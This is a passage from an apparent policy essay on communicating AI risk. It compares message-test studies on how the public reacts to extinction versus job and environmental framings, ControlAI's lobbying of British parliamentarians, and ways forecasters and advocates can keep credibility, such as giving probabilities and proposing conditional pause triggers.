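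| Harm | Score on the lab's index |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction had the lowest score of all the harms tested. The index only compares the harms with one another, so extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some were willing to do more than answer questions.

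*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents, also found that extinction was the weakest theme, while jobs and children did best. The least effective message was therefore the same in both studies, but the most effective one was different. The news may affect such rankings. Social Change Lab noticed more anger about child safety in participants' written answers during the week when the scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok peaked.

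Part of the problem may be how campaigners describe extinction. In the study behind *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. So people can respond to a severe future danger if they can picture someone it hurts, which is harder when everyone is a victim.

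A weak message also isn't necessarily harmful. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. A campaigner who talks about extinction may miss a chance to recruit someone, but she probably doesn't reduce support for campaigns about jobs or discrimination.

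These studies compared dangers, so they provide little evidence about how people react to dates. A voter who isn't worried about extinction might pay more attention if she heard that it could happen within five years, or she might find the claim even harder to believe.

A trial on the public may not predict how legislators will behave, even though ControlAI's experience seems to contradict such a trial: more than 100 British parliamentarians signed a statement that mentions extinction. Those who met ControlAI had chosen to do so and could question an adviser who knew the subject, while participants in a survey experiment only read a text.

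Legislators can also do more in response than the public can. An ordinary person who learns that AI might kill everyone has no obvious next step, while someone who learns about a planned data centre can object to it at a council meeting. An MP can question a minister about the risk of extinction or propose an amendment. If people act when they think they can achieve something, the same message could be much more likely to prompt an MP to act than her constituents.

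ControlAI didn't try a different message on a comparable group of parliamentarians, so nobody knows whether the extinction message worked better than another would have. A statement about job losses might have attracted twice as many signatures, or it might have attracted very few because unions and other groups already raise that subject.

Some campaigners would start with familiar harms and move on to extinction once people are listening. Someone who spent about a year at PauseAI's global organisation now thinks this strategy is a bad idea. They used to think that anyone who joined for another reason would eventually come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to share the moral concerns. The strategy could fail because a resident who opposes a data centre may stop campaigning once it is defeated.

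### How to reduce these harms

Forecasters can protect their credibility by giving probabilities. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice they were given. Adding the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. Participants saw outcomes repeatedly, which nobody can do with AGI, but the result suggests that ordinary people can use a probability when they have a specific decision to make.

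A forecaster can also say in advance what would change her mind. One commenter on the LessWrong post listed signs that would be visible by 2027 or 2028, such as whether companies start building training systems that use five gigawatts of power and whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues keep growing. If a forecaster names such signs now and later changes her predicted date because of them, a minister can see that she is following a rule; otherwise, he may think she is making excuses. Another commenter wanted people to write detailed scenarios for longer timelines, in the style of *AI 2027*. Such scenarios would make it harder for the public to mistake the earliest forecast for the typical one.

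Wide forecast ranges can also do harm by giving people a reason to delay. A commenter called Denis warned Elmore that opponents of action on tobacco and climate change had used scientific uncertainty this way, and that people could do the same with AI timelines. An adviser who gives a minister a range should therefore recommend a measure that would be worth taking across most of it, such as requiring developers to report dangerous incidents. The recommendation also gives the minister a way to respond to the danger other than trying to win the AI race.

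Advocates could reduce the conflict over timing by asking now for a pause that would start later. For example, legislators could give a regulator the power to halt training if AI systems take over most AI research, or if outside testers find that a company can't control its model. Elmore would get the public discussion she wants, and no company would give up its lead today. But legislators would have to choose the trigger before they understand the technology well, and companies would have a reason to hide that they had reached it.

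It is easier to find out which message works better. ControlAI could randomly split the next 100 parliamentarians it meets into two equal groups, show one group a statement about extinction and the other a statement about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and count how many in each group sign and how many later ask a minister a question.
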